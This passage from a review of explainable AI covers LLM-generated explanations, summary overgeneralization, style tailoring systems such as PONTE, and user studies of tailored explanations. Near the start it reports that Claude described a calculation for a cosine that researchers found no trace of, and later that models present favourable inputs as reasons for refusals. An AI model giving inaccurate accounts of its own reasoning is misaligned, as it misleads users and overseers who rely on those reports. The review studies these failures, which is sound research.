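Claude was less accurate in describing how it handled the cosine of a large number, where it mentioned a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. It was more accurate about the square root of 0.64, and the steps it gave matched what they saw in the activations. Models can also use methods familiar to people. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, which start over as the months do.

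### Summaries that claim too much

Language models also simplify texts written by people, and they often drop restrictions on the claims. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models made broader claims than the originals, even when told to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. A typical error would be to turn "the drug lowered blood pressure in men over 60 in this trial" into "the drug lowers blood pressure".

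The models' summaries were also more likely to overgeneralize than summaries written by people, with an odds ratio of 4.85. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which is itself a loose simplification. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralized, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives a rate of about 55% for the models, which is less than three times the human rate.

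These models were current in early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. Explanations of AI systems could easily contain the same error. Suppose the instructions for the heart network state that it was right for 85% of patients aged 40 to 70 at one hospital. A shorter, plain-language version might tell a 30-year-old elsewhere that the network is right 85% of the time, although no evidence supports that.

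### Useful falsehoods

People sometimes deliberately use simplifications that are false. A physics student may calculate the path of a ball as if there were no air, because the answer is close enough and the main causes are easier to see. Philosophers call this idealization. In 2022, the philosopher Will Fleisher argued that useful falsehoods can help people understand AI too. On this view, a moderator can learn something about Detoxify from LIME's weighted sum, even though the network does not simply add up a score for each word.

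Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, require an explanation to be relevant to the purpose of the question, to allow the listener to act in a more informed way, and to be at least approximately true. For example, if someone asks why a car is red, two true answers are that someone painted it red and that it reflects light with wavelengths of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres. The second answer is relevant in a physics lesson but not in a paint shop.

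Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that a less accurate model may explain more. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects correctly, except for one pair that it wrongly treats as the same. A perfectly accurate model would include this exception as one of its rules. A simpler model that leaves it out would let people say the network compares objects and makes a mistake on this pair.

Idealization is hardest to justify when a lot depends on the explanation. Pîslar and colleagues note that faithfulness matters especially in high-stakes uses, where trust and accountability depend on understanding how the model reasons. Similarly, the Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to know the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn against "just-so stories", which make people feel they understand a model when they don't.

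Hardly anyone could use a complete description of the network, so explanations have to simplify, and the resulting errors matter if they affect the listener's decision. Physicists who leave out air resistance know that it matters for a feather and can put it back into the calculation. The heart patient has no such knowledge of the network, so someone else has to check whether a simplification is safe for his purpose.

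Suppose a hospital offers a scan to everyone with an estimated risk above 0.5, and a cardiologist wonders whether to repeat a patient's exercise test without his beta-blocker. An attribution treats the network's estimate as a sum in which the patient's low heart rate contributed 0.12. Subtracting that would lower the estimate from 0.71 to 0.59, which still qualifies him for the scan, so repeating the test would seem pointless. But the network might give a low heart rate much more weight in patients who also have chest pain. If the cardiologist ran the network again with a peak of 160 beats a minute, the estimate might be 0.45, below the cutoff for the scan. The attribution would then have been a fair explanation of why the estimate was high, but a bad guide to whether to repeat the test.

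## Putting an explanation into words for different audiences

Once a system has chosen which facts to give the heart patient, and in how much detail, it has to put them into sentences. Older programs mostly wrote a separate sentence for each score. Researchers now usually give the scores to a large language model, which can connect them in a readable paragraph but may also misstate them.

### From a table of weights to a paragraph

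Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain unwelcome decisions, such as refused loans. The attributions came from SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect on the prediction over all possible combinations of inputs. For each decision, the language model received a prompt with five parts:

1. Background on the data and on what the system predicts.
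2. A description of what SHAP values mean.
3. The applicant's details, next to the typical values for accepted applicants, with the predicted probability and the cutoff.
4. The three inputs with the largest SHAP values.
5. Instructions on content and style.

One applicant had asked to repay a loan over 48 months. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained that this had counted most heavily against the application, and that accepted applicants had asked for about 18 months on average. It could make that comparison only because the prompt included the typical values. A SHAP value alone would have shown that the 48-month term counted against the applicant, but not that it was unusually long.

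The most common error was presenting something in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal. Smaller models did this with 51% to 59% of the favourable inputs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 3%. In data on employees, for example, one to five years of work experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors "plausible falsehoods". They are hard to catch because the false version sounds more sensible than the true one.

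A program can catch many of these errors by comparing the text with the table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses one language model to list the value, direction and rank that the text gives for each input. Ordinary code compares this list with the SHAP table, and the model that wrote the text corrects the mismatches. One draft about a student got a value wrong (5 instead of 4 for going out), reversed the effect of weekend drinking and swapped the order of two inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds of correction cut the number of unfaithful texts by 90%. The code checks the text only against the SHAP table, so it can't detect whether the table itself misrepresents the model.

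### PONTE: adjustable style, fixed numbers

*PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) adds the reader's preferences to this kind of loop, storing them as four numbers between 0 and 1. Technicality runs from plain language to exact figures and specialist terms, and verbosity from clipped statements to flowing prose. Depth runs from separate facts to an account of how they interact, and actionability from describing the decision to listing steps that would change it. New users start with preset values for a role, such as patient or clinician.

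PONTE then works as follows:

1. A language model writes a draft from the prediction, the attribution or counterfactual, and the four preferences. It can also receive passages from vetted literature, so that it doesn't have to rely on its memory for medical background.
2. The draft has to mark every figure with a tag. Code extracts the tagged figures and compares them with the originals, allowing a difference of 0.05. It also checks that the draft mentions every input that the counterfactual changes.
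3. A language model scores the draft on the four style scales. The draft fails if it is more than 0.2 away from the reader's preferences.
4. If the draft fails either check, the writer gets a list of the problems and tries again, up to ten times.
5. The reader comments on the finished text in ordinary language. A language model translates the comment into a change $\Delta_t$, with a value between −1 and 1 for each preference, and PONTE updates the preferences $s_t$:

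$$s_{t+1}=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\bigl(s_t+0.2\,\Delta_t\bigr)$$

Suppose the heart patient's preferences are 0.2 for technicality, 0.5 for verbosity, 0.3 for depth and 0.6 for actionability. He writes, "Too long. What can I do about it?" If the language model translates this as (0, −1, 0, 1), his verbosity falls to 0.3 and his actionability rises to 0.8. Each comment can change a preference by at most 0.2, which limits the effect of one irritable comment but also means he would need three comments to get the shortest possible text.

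Vineis and colleagues tested PONTE on predictions of diabetes and loan default. They compared it with a single draft from the same prompts, without checks or rewriting. The table shows how many texts passed.

| Data and language model | Complete, single draft | Complete, PONTE | Right style, single draft | Right style, PONTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Diabetes, GPT-OSS-20b | 95% | 97% | 39% | 94% |
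| Loans, Kimi K2.5 | 88% | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Loans, GPT-OSS-20b | 91% | 98% | 86% | 99% |

The figures were already correct in 96% to 99% of single drafts, and PONTE raised this to 100%. Successful texts needed fewer than two rounds of refinement on average.

These pass rates are less impressive than they look, because PONTE rewrites each text until it passes the same checks. The checks also cover the figures better than the words around them. A text could correctly give the patient's peak heart rate as 118 and its weight as +0.12, then wrongly attribute the low rate to smoking. If the tolerance of 0.05 applies to the absolute difference between two numbers, a text could also report a weight of −0.03 as +0.01 and still pass.

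Seventeen people also rated the style of each text as low, medium or high on the four scales. Their ratings differed from the target by an average of 0.29 levels for technicality, 0.43 for verbosity, 0.54 for actionability and 0.62 for depth. If the targets were spread evenly over the three levels, someone who always answered "medium" would be off by 0.67 on average. The readers could therefore tell how technical a text was, but probably not how deep it was. Nine of the 17 were computer scientists, and all of them were imagining themselves as patients, clinicians, loan applicants or bank officers.

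### One prompt, three profiles

*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach. The system chooses among SHAP, LIME and Anchor (which produces if-then rules) and looks up relevant passages in a collection of documents. It then prompts a language model to write the explanation for one of three kinds of reader. Machine-learning engineers get technical details and raw output, domain experts get the vocabulary of their field, and non-technical users get plain language with examples. Readers don't have to train the system with feedback, and they can ask follow-up questions in a chat.

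The study gives little evidence that the three texts suit their readers. A language model filled in the satisfaction questionnaires in place of people, and its average ratings for the three profiles were close together. For SHAP explanations of heart-disease predictions, the system used an average of 2,104 tokens for domain experts and 2,110 for non-technical users. These counts include the prompt, so we can't tell from them how long the texts were or whether a cardiologist and a patient would receive noticeably different ones.

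Musicco and colleagues tested whether naming the reader in the prompt is enough to suit a text to that reader. They compared this approach with their own system, in which one language model plans the text, another writes it and a third reviews it. To judge the results, they collected sentences from medical papers, engineering papers and MedlinePlus, a US government website that explains health topics to the public. A program identified which collection each text resembled most. When the prompt just named patients as the readers, 1% to 27% of the texts most resembled MedlinePlus. With planning and review, the share was 79% for stroke and 99% for diabetes.

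This test favours texts that omit the model's figures, since MedlinePlus is unlikely to discuss attribution weights. The full system's texts for patients left out all the patient's measurements and moved factors that a patient can change, such as body mass index, up by an average of 0.6 places.

When another language model read the patient texts, it correctly identified whether a factor pushed the prediction up or down for only 70% of the factors, compared with 100% in the texts for clinicians and data scientists. The reviewer caught some errors of this kind, such as a draft that listed high blood pressure as a reason for a positive stroke prediction when in that case it had counted against it.

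### Can readers tell the versions apart?

The largest test of tailored texts used everyday questions instead of AI decisions. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) compiled 13,392 questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" and had GPT-4 answer each one for readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. For 400 of the questions, three people read each answer and guessed which level it was written for.

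The majority of readers guessed the intended level of GPT-4's answers correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Readers thought most of the answers were written for high-school level. For 40 questions, the researchers also picked texts from the web, taking elementary-level ones from a forum for simple explanations and graduate-level ones from journals. Readers correctly identified the level of 79% of these texts. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers could choose texts that people had already written for the right audience.

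As the level increased, GPT-4's answers grew from an average of 4.6 sentences to 8.5, and the share of words outside a list of 2,000 common ones rose from 43% to 55%. But on a standard readability scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the averages for the three levels were only 54, 46 and 35. Most of the answers, including those meant for people who had only finished elementary school, fell between high-school and college difficulty. Joshi and colleagues call this "interpretation collapse".

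Readability scores are themselves a crude measure. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) uses a related formula, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs from the average number of words in a sentence, $a$, and the average number of syllables in a word, $b$:

$$\text{grade}=11.8\,b+0.39\,a-15.59$$

The Flesch-Kincaid grade formula uses only sentence length and syllables per word, so it doesn't measure whether a reader knows the terms. "Your heart did not speed up as much as we would expect during exercise" has 14 words and 18 syllables, which gives a grade of 5.0. "Chronotropic incompetence increased the predicted probability of coronary disease" means something similar but has 9 words and 26 syllables, which gives a grade of 22. Those two grades are in a sensible order, but "Your ST segment was flat" gets 2.9, which suggests that an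 eight-year-old could follow it, even though the patient has never heard of an ST segment.

Joshi and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) tested models from 2025 on 98 scientific questions. Each model wrote five versions of each answer, for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. Jargon, the number of facts and length should all rise from each version to the next. The table shows how often they rose at every step.

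| Model | Jargon | Number of facts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46% | 33% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% |

Five versions in random order would rise at every step only once in 120 times, so even the weaker results are better than chance. But the models were far better at making texts longer than at making them more advanced, and they did best when the readers differed greatly. GPT-5.1 used more jargon for a junior PhD student than for a college student in 95% of cases, but more for a senior researcher than for a postdoc in only 28%. A senior researcher may not need more jargon than a postdoc, so some of these failures are minor. When the five readers ranged from a child to an expert, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking increased the jargon at every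 step for 80% of the questions.

Texts about the output of an AI system can be harder to adapt because their subject is already technical. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) generated 72 explanations of work plans for teams of robots and people, each meant for an AI expert, a specialist in finance or administration, or a non-expert. Five computer scientists tried to identify the intended reader, and were right for 49.8% of the explanations about a construction site and 62.4% of those about a farm. For the explanations meant for non-experts, they were right for only 37% (construction site) and 23% (farm). Vázquez and colleagues think this is partly because the plans were full of terms such as "Pareto optimality".

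Five raters are too few to support firm conclusions, and the study's design made their task harder. The researchers combined every profile with every tone, so the prompts for half of the non-expert texts also specified a formal, technical tone. A rater who took one of these for an expert's text was arguably right.

### Style is separate from expertise

One cardiologist may prefer three bullet points while another with the same knowledge prefers a full paragraph, and either may change their mind at the end of a long shift. *Mind the Prompt* therefore treats tone, level of detail and format as separate settings. Thirty-two people each read one explanation of a construction plan and described its style. Twenty-six recognized the tone, 19 the level of detail and 14 the format. Most of those who received a "detailed" text thought it was a summary, probably because they had nothing to compare it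 with.

The participants then chose their own settings and rated a new version. Of their 96 ratings of tone, detail and format, 40 went up and 30 went down. People may not know which style they want until they have seen it, which is a reason to make the style easy to change. Panigrahi and August gave 16 people a chatbot with a complexity slider, and 13 of them liked the flexibility. Ten wanted the slider's five positions to differ more.

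Commercial assistants let users choose a style of response. In November 2024, Anthropic gave Claude three presets called Formal, Concise and Explanatory, and let users create a style from samples of their own writing. A year later, OpenAI's presets for ChatGPT included Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky and Efficient. Most of these names describe a manner of speaking, so a user who picks "Friendly" hasn't told the assistant how much they know about a subject, such as whether they understand a medical term like "ST segment".

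An explanation can also be a chart or a conversation. A bar chart would show the heart patient at a glance that his chest pain counted for more than his cholesterol, but a sentence is better for explaining why a heart should speed up during exercise. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite studies in which laypeople preferred a written account to the raw attribution scores. A conversation lets readers ask about whatever the first answer left unclear. According to Corrales and colleagues, most clinicians and machine-learning professionals who tried TalkToModel, a system that answers questions about a model's predictions, preferred it to a conventional dashboard. However, every reply in a conversation needs the same checks against the source numbers as the first.

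### How tone changes the apparent certainty

A change of tone can alter a claim even when nobody intends it to. The heart network's estimate for the patient is 0.71. These are three ways a language model might put it:

| Requested tone | Possible sentence | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | "The model estimates a 71% probability of heart disease." | None |
| Reassuring | "There may be a small problem with your heart." | A probable illness becomes a minor possibility |
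| Brief and direct | "You have heart disease." | An estimate becomes a diagnosis |

Words such as "may" and "the model estimates" express uncertainty, but they make a sentence longer and stiffer, so they may get cut when someone asks for a short or friendly text. The reasons can also change. "Your low heart rate raised the estimate" describes the network, but it can turn into "your heart is in trouble because it beats too slowly", a claim about the patient's body that an attribution can't support. PONTE's check on figures would miss both changes if the sentence contained no figure. In the system that Musicco and colleagues built, the reviewer has to check that a text describes the model's behaviour and doesn't offer a diagnosis or a cause. These mistakes matter because fluent, well-framed explanations can keep people trusting wrong outputs (*Quality Without Usefulness*, 2026).

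Tone can also depend on who the reader is. Van den Bulck and colleagues measured tone as $(p-n)/(p+n)$, where $p$ and $n$ are the numbers of positive and negative words. When GPT-4.1 wrote to students whom a system had assigned to remedial classes, its texts scored 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys. When the researchers relabelled the girls as boys and changed nothing else, the score for their texts fell to 0.36.

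Personal details in the prompt can also change an explanation's content. When the prompt disclosed the race of rejected law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer that race or gender had played no part in the decision to 38% of the explanations for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. The texts were limited to 250 words, so the disclaimer left less room for the explanation itself. Texts for non-white applicants covered 15% of the less important inputs on average, compared with 28% when the prompt didn't mention race. A company tailoring its explanations should therefore tell the language model what the reader knows and prefers, and leave out personal details that the explanation doesn't need.

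### Language and culture

Most of this evidence comes from a narrow group of people. In 2024, Uwe Peters and Mary Carman reviewed more than 200 user studies of explainable AI and found that most had sampled only Western populations, yet drew conclusions about people in general. ELI-WHY recruited its participants in the United States and defined its levels by American schooling.

Psychologists have found that people in individualist Western countries more often explain behaviour by a person's character or intentions, while people in many other countries pay more attention to the situation. These findings are about explanations of what people do, so it is unclear how far they apply to explanations of an AI's risk estimate. But they suggest that a style of explanation that suits readers in Chicago may not suit readers in Seoul.

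Translation also raises practical problems. In German, a system that addresses the patient directly has to choose between the formal "Sie" and the familiar "du". PONTE's check on figures would work in any language because it only compares tagged numbers, but a formula fitted to English syllables or a list of common English words would not.

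## Whether tailored explanations help people understand

A tailored explanation can match its intended style and please its readers without helping them understand. To find out whether tailoring helps, researchers have to give people both tailored and standard explanations, then compare how well those people answer questions or make decisions with each.

Few studies do this. More often, researchers show everyone the same explanation and look for differences between people. Suppose a bar chart of the heart network's weights helps cardiologists but confuses patients. That result doesn't show whether patients need their own version or whether a clearer chart would suit everyone. Studies often don't examine even these differences. A 2025 review of explainable AI in healthcare found 25 papers whose participants had mixed levels of expertise, and only five of them analysed the effect of expertise.

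### Different people, same explanation

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, showed videos of three robots to 96 students on a university AI course and 83 online workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. The robots had to cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food, and all made the same moves. One robot gave reasons for its moves in plain English, one only announced them ("I will move right"), and one displayed a row of unlabelled numbers. These numbers were the program's estimates of how much reward each possible move would bring, which show which move the program rated highest but not why.

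Both groups liked the robot that gave reasons best overall, but they disagreed about the other two. The AI students had about twice the odds of ranking the numbers higher, while the online workers had about twice the odds of ranking the plain announcements higher. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, but they judged the robot that displayed numbers to be more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers to find faults, although few had worked out what the numbers meant. Some online workers also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them.

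So technical training does not keep people from trusting an explanation too much, and may even encourage it when the explanation looks mathematical. An engineer who sees "+0.12" next to a heart rate could easily make the same mistake. But the participants only ranked the robots, and nobody tested whether they could predict what a robot would do next.

Conati, Verbert and colleagues, in *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, describe an experiment that did measure learning. It used a program that teaches students an algorithm and offers hints when it predicts that they are not learning well. Some students could open an explanation of why they had received a hint, and others could not. Those with explanations trusted the hints more and found them more helpful, but other effects depended on the student:

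- Good readers were less confused by the hints when they had explanations. Weaker readers were more confused, probably because the explanations contained a lot of text.
- Students who scored low on conscientiousness, the tendency to be disciplined and follow rules, learned more with explanations. Those who scored high learned less.
- Students who enjoy mental effort, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition, paid more attention to the explanations.

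Conati and colleagues suggest replacing some text with pictures for weaker readers. This is plausible, but the experiment compared explanations with no explanations, so it didn't test whether more pictures would help. The researchers also looked at eleven traits and several outcomes, which makes it more likely that some effects are due to chance. The conscientiousness result most needs to be replicated, since it is hard to see why explanations would make disciplined students learn less.

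A larger study found much smaller differences. Nimmo and colleagues gave 149 people 20 minutes to check Detoxify's verdicts on up to 100 comments, with LIME's ten most important words highlighted in each. Participants then answered twelve questions about how the system worked, worth up to 15 points. Scores were significantly lower among older participants and those more open to new ideas, but were not significantly related to gender, experience with AI or the other four main personality traits. A 60-year-old scored about 1.7 points less than an otherwise similar 30-year-old. Age and all five personality traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

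The researchers doubt the result for openness, because their ten-question personality test measures that trait less reliably than the others. The result for experience is also limited, because almost all the participants were beginners. They rated their experience with AI between 1 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, with an average of about 3. The study suggests that lay people are much alike in how well they understand a list of highlighted words, but it can't show whether an engineer and a patient are alike.

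Traits also mattered little in a test of a system that recommends videos and articles to students. Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026), in *Visual or Textual*, gave 54 people the same explanations in two formats. One used colours, word clouds and bar charts to show how a video related to the concepts a student had not understood. The other gave the same percentages in sentences. The visual version made people trust the system more and feel more satisfied with it, but they felt about as much in control, and felt they understood how the system worked about as well, with either version. A few traits made a difference. For example, the visual version increased trust more among more conscientious people. But most people were better off with the visual version whatever their personality, technical expertise or experience with charts.

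Ain and colleagues conclude that a simple, interactive and well-designed picture can serve most users. *Is More Always Better?* (Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that opinions of more or less detailed explanations varied with the type of user and the explanation's goal. The two results are compatible, because people could agree on a format and still want different amounts of detail. The 2026 study also had too few participants to reliably detect effects smaller than medium-sized, so it could have missed smaller differences between people. It measured only students' opinions, not whether they chose better videos.

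### Feeling informed and being informed

Researchers often ask people whether they understand instead of giving them a quiz, because it takes only one question. In the Detoxify study, Nimmo and colleagues did both, and how well people thought they understood the system was almost uncorrelated with their quiz scores (0.01). People who felt they understood the system tended to trust it slightly more, with a correlation of 0.20.

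In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts and images of the kind that explainable AI produces, including LIME and SHAP charts and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Everyone saw each picture twice, once on its own and once next to a text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that explained how to read the picture and what it meant in this case.

With the text, people's agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were statistically significant, and neither was much smaller among the 75 people who passed every attention check. An earlier run with 63 other people and an older model gave similar results.

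Everyone read the same text, so the study tests whether adding text to a chart helps, not whether tailoring that text does. People who seldom used explanation tools reported larger gains in both understanding and trust than people who used them often. But people who often used AI in general gained more trust than those who seldom did. A user model that recorded only "experienced" would therefore miss the difference between experience with explanation tools and experience with AI in general.

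It is unclear whether the participants learned anything. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes systems. Nearly all of the gain in trust was statistically associated with the gain in perceived understanding, so if that understanding was an illusion, the trust was probably unwarranted too.

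The texts gave people another reason to trust the predictions. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to include any relevant improvements in accuracy and to present the picture as a decision-support tool. The text about the circuit board reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That may be true and worth knowing, but it could increase a reader's trust in the system without helping them understand the heatmap.

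### Experiments that adapted the explanation

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) measured people's decisions instead of their opinions. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a small city full of roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a picture with highlighted regions or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Participants had learned to recognize wrong suggestions by explanations that mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather.

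In the first experiment, 30 people tried all three formats. They liked sentences best, and they accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with highlighted pictures. Decision trees took longest to read, but people were less likely to make several mistakes in a row when using them. People did not do especially well with the format they preferred, so letting them choose would not have given them the one that worked best for them.

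The second experiment, with 60 new participants, tested a method that takes both preference and performance into account. The system keeps two sets of probabilities for showing each format. One, $d_P$, depends on whether the driver has asked to see more or less of it. The other, $d_T$, depends on how often the driver has gone wrong with it. The system then mixes them:

$$d_B=\lambda\, d_P+(1-\lambda)\, d_T$$

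A neural network that predicts which way the driver will turn determines $\lambda$, which is high if the driver is likely to choose correctly and low if a mistake is likely. For example, if a driver loves highlighted pictures but often goes wrong with them, the probability of showing a picture might be 0.6 in $d_P$ and 0.1 in $d_T$. When $\lambda$ is 0.8, the driver sees a picture with a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. When $\lambda$ is 0.2, the probability falls to 0.20.

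Each participant used this balanced method and one alternative. People accepted significantly less wrong advice with the balanced method than with formats chosen at random or by preference alone. They also took shorter routes with it than with the preference-only system. During the drive, they gave more positive feedback to the preference-only system, but afterwards they tended to say that the balanced one had suited them better. They seem to have cared more about reaching the goal than about seeing their favourite format.

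This is good evidence against simply giving people what they like. The evidence for tailoring is weaker. Few designers would pick formats at random, so a more realistic comparison is with a system that gives everyone sentences, the best format in the first experiment. The researchers found no significant difference in that comparison. They see this as encouraging, because with the balanced method designers could avoid having to find out which format is best. But the 60 participants were split across four comparisons, and about 15 people in each is too few to show that two methods are equally good.

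The balanced method also requires the correct turn, both to count mistakes and to predict them. A satnav might have that information, but the heart network can't determine for certain who is ill. If it could, nobody would need to judge whether to believe its estimate.

Another experiment adapted the content of an AI assistant's answers to people's expertise. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 16 users of a business software platform answered certification questions with the assistant's help. They had ten minutes for each of two sets of eight questions. For one set, the assistant gave its standard answers. For the other, it gave novices more examples, step-by-step directions and less jargon, and it gave experts short, technical answers. Three experts never used the assistant, which left 13 people. The table shows the share of correct answers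 on questions for which they used it.

| Answers from the assistant | Novices (5) | Intermediates (4) | Experts (4) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.2% | 56.3% | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| Tailored | 56.0% | 51.3% | 74.2% | 62.0% |

These differences are too small to mean much. With eight questions in a set, one more correct answer raised a person's score by at least 12.5 points, so a few lucky guesses could have produced the whole pattern.

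The participants' reactions were also mixed. They rated the tailored answers as slightly more helpful but harder to understand, and reported more mental effort and frustration. The answers for novices were longer and took longer to arrive, which is a disadvantage in a timed test. Later, four of the novices compared pairs of answers to their own questions without a time limit. They found the tailored version easier to understand in 86% of the comparisons and more helpful in 79%. A tailored explanation that suits a patient reading at home can therefore still annoy him in a ten-minute appointment.

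Participants also relied on the assistant differently depending on the type of answer. With standard answers, they said the assistant gave them the solution directly for 47% of the questions, and they worked it out from the answer for 18%. With tailored answers, the figures were 23% and 35%. Li and colleagues suggest that tailoring may encourage deeper thinking. But guessing also rose, from 35% to 42%, so the tailored answers may instead have made the solution harder to find.

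Other evidence is just as patchy. The puzzle game study had encouraging results but few players, and the tests of ExPerT's tailored answers measured satisfaction, not learning. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) mentions a study in which personalized explanations were significantly less effective. In this field, "less effective" usually means worse at helping people make good decisions.

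### Why help for novices can hinder experts

Education research offers a better-tested reason to adapt explanations. In the 1990s, Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller studied trainee electricians learning to read circuit diagrams. Beginners learned more when the diagram had written explanations on it. After more training, trainees did better with the diagram alone. This is an example of the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can become useless or harmful as they learn more.

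The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A beginner looking at a circuit diagram without text has to work out what each symbol means and how the circuit functions at the same time. Adding text leaves less to work out. An experienced electrician already knows what the text says, but printed words are hard to ignore, so the electrician reads them anyway and checks them against the diagram, which takes attention away from the circuit.

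A 2025 meta-analysis by Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues covered 60 experiments and almost 6,000 learners. People with little prior knowledge learned more with a lot of guidance, by about half a standard deviation, while people with more prior knowledge learned more with little guidance, by nearly as much. Both effects are substantial for education, and the evidence for them is much stronger than any single study of AI explanations provides.

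The same paragraph can't be ideal for both the heart patient and the cardiologist. The patient needs the sentence about a healthy heart speeding up during exercise, but the cardiologist has to read past it to reach the information she needs.

However, the effect may be weaker for AI explanations than for lessons. Learners in these experiments usually had to study all of the material, whereas a cardiologist can skip a sentence of an AI explanation, especially one behind a link. Most of the experiments also taught topics with known right answers over a period of study, while a person reading about a risk estimate may spend two minutes on it and never see another. The effect concerns knowledge of the subject, so it is no reason to adapt explanations to someone's personality, age or gender.

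It also makes mistakes about the user more harmful. Li and colleagues had planned to estimate expertise from people's writing, because experts on the platform had been found to write longer questions with more jargon. In the timed test, the pattern reversed. Novices often copied the exam's wording, so their questions averaged 20 words per sentence, compared with 11 for experts, and contained more technical terms. A system that used these clues would have taken the novices for experts and given them the shortest and most technical answers.

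### One version per person, or one per role

Nimmo and colleagues ask whether personalized explanations are a "rabbit hole" and argue that researchers should work out what larger groups need, such as data scientists, experts in a field and regulators, before studying fine differences between individuals. Researchers often study age, gender and personality partly because the data are easy to collect, and the websites that recruit participants often supply them.

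There are strong practical reasons to write a few versions of an explanation, one for each role. People in different roles have different decisions to make, and a system usually doesn't have to infer a user's role. A hospital that writes one explanation template for cardiologists and another for patients can test each with fifty readers, find the sentence that most of them misread and correct it. If a language model writes a new text for every patient, each text has only one reader, and nobody can test it on others first. Two patients with the same result might also get different explanations, which would be hard to justify if one of them complained.

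Individual tailoring also depends on measurements that most systems can't make. Conati and colleagues could predict whether a student was a good reader with 68% accuracy after 30 seconds, but only with an eye tracker. Suppose an explanation has one version for good readers and another for weak readers, and each version helps the right reader as much as it hinders the wrong one. At 68% accuracy, the 32% of wrong guesses would cancel out an equal number of right ones, leaving 36% of the benefit of perfect guessing. A plain version that suited both groups moderately well might easily do better.

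Explanations may need to be tailored to more than a person's role, because people in the same role can know very different things. For example, one patient may be a retired nurse and another may never have heard the word "cholesterol". The expertise reversal effect suggests that no single explanation for patients would be ideal for both.

None of these experiments compared individually tailored explanations with well-made versions for each role, which is the comparison a hospital would need. Until one does, the most sensible design is probably a few tested versions, with definitions and extra detail that readers can open. Li and colleagues also recommend giving users some control, such as a switch for answer length, because the novices' preferences changed with how much time they had.

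But readers can only ask for more if they notice that they need it. In the Detoxify study, people's sense of understanding was a poor guide to their scores, so a patient who has misread the text may see no reason to open the link. For important decisions, a doctor could ask the patient to explain in his own words why his risk is high, which takes a minute and can reveal a misunderstanding that the link would not.

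### How tailoring can do harm

Explanations that people prefer can lead to worse decisions. In 2021, Maxwell Szymanski and colleagues found that users preferred visual explanations, but lay users performed better with text, as Ain and colleagues note. In the driving experiment, tailoring explanations to people's preferences made them accept more wrong advice. A company that adjusts its explanations to get the best ratings could cause the same problem without noticing, because people rate an explanation before they find out whether it misled them.

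A related danger is overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. An explanation in familiar words feels more trustworthy, which helps only when the output is correct. Measuring trust alone can't reveal overreliance, because an explanation that raised trust in correct and incorrect predictions alike would look like a success. Silva and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately including wrong advice. Novices may be at particular risk. In the certification test, experts were more likely to recognize and ignore the assistant's false statements, which other users often failed to do.

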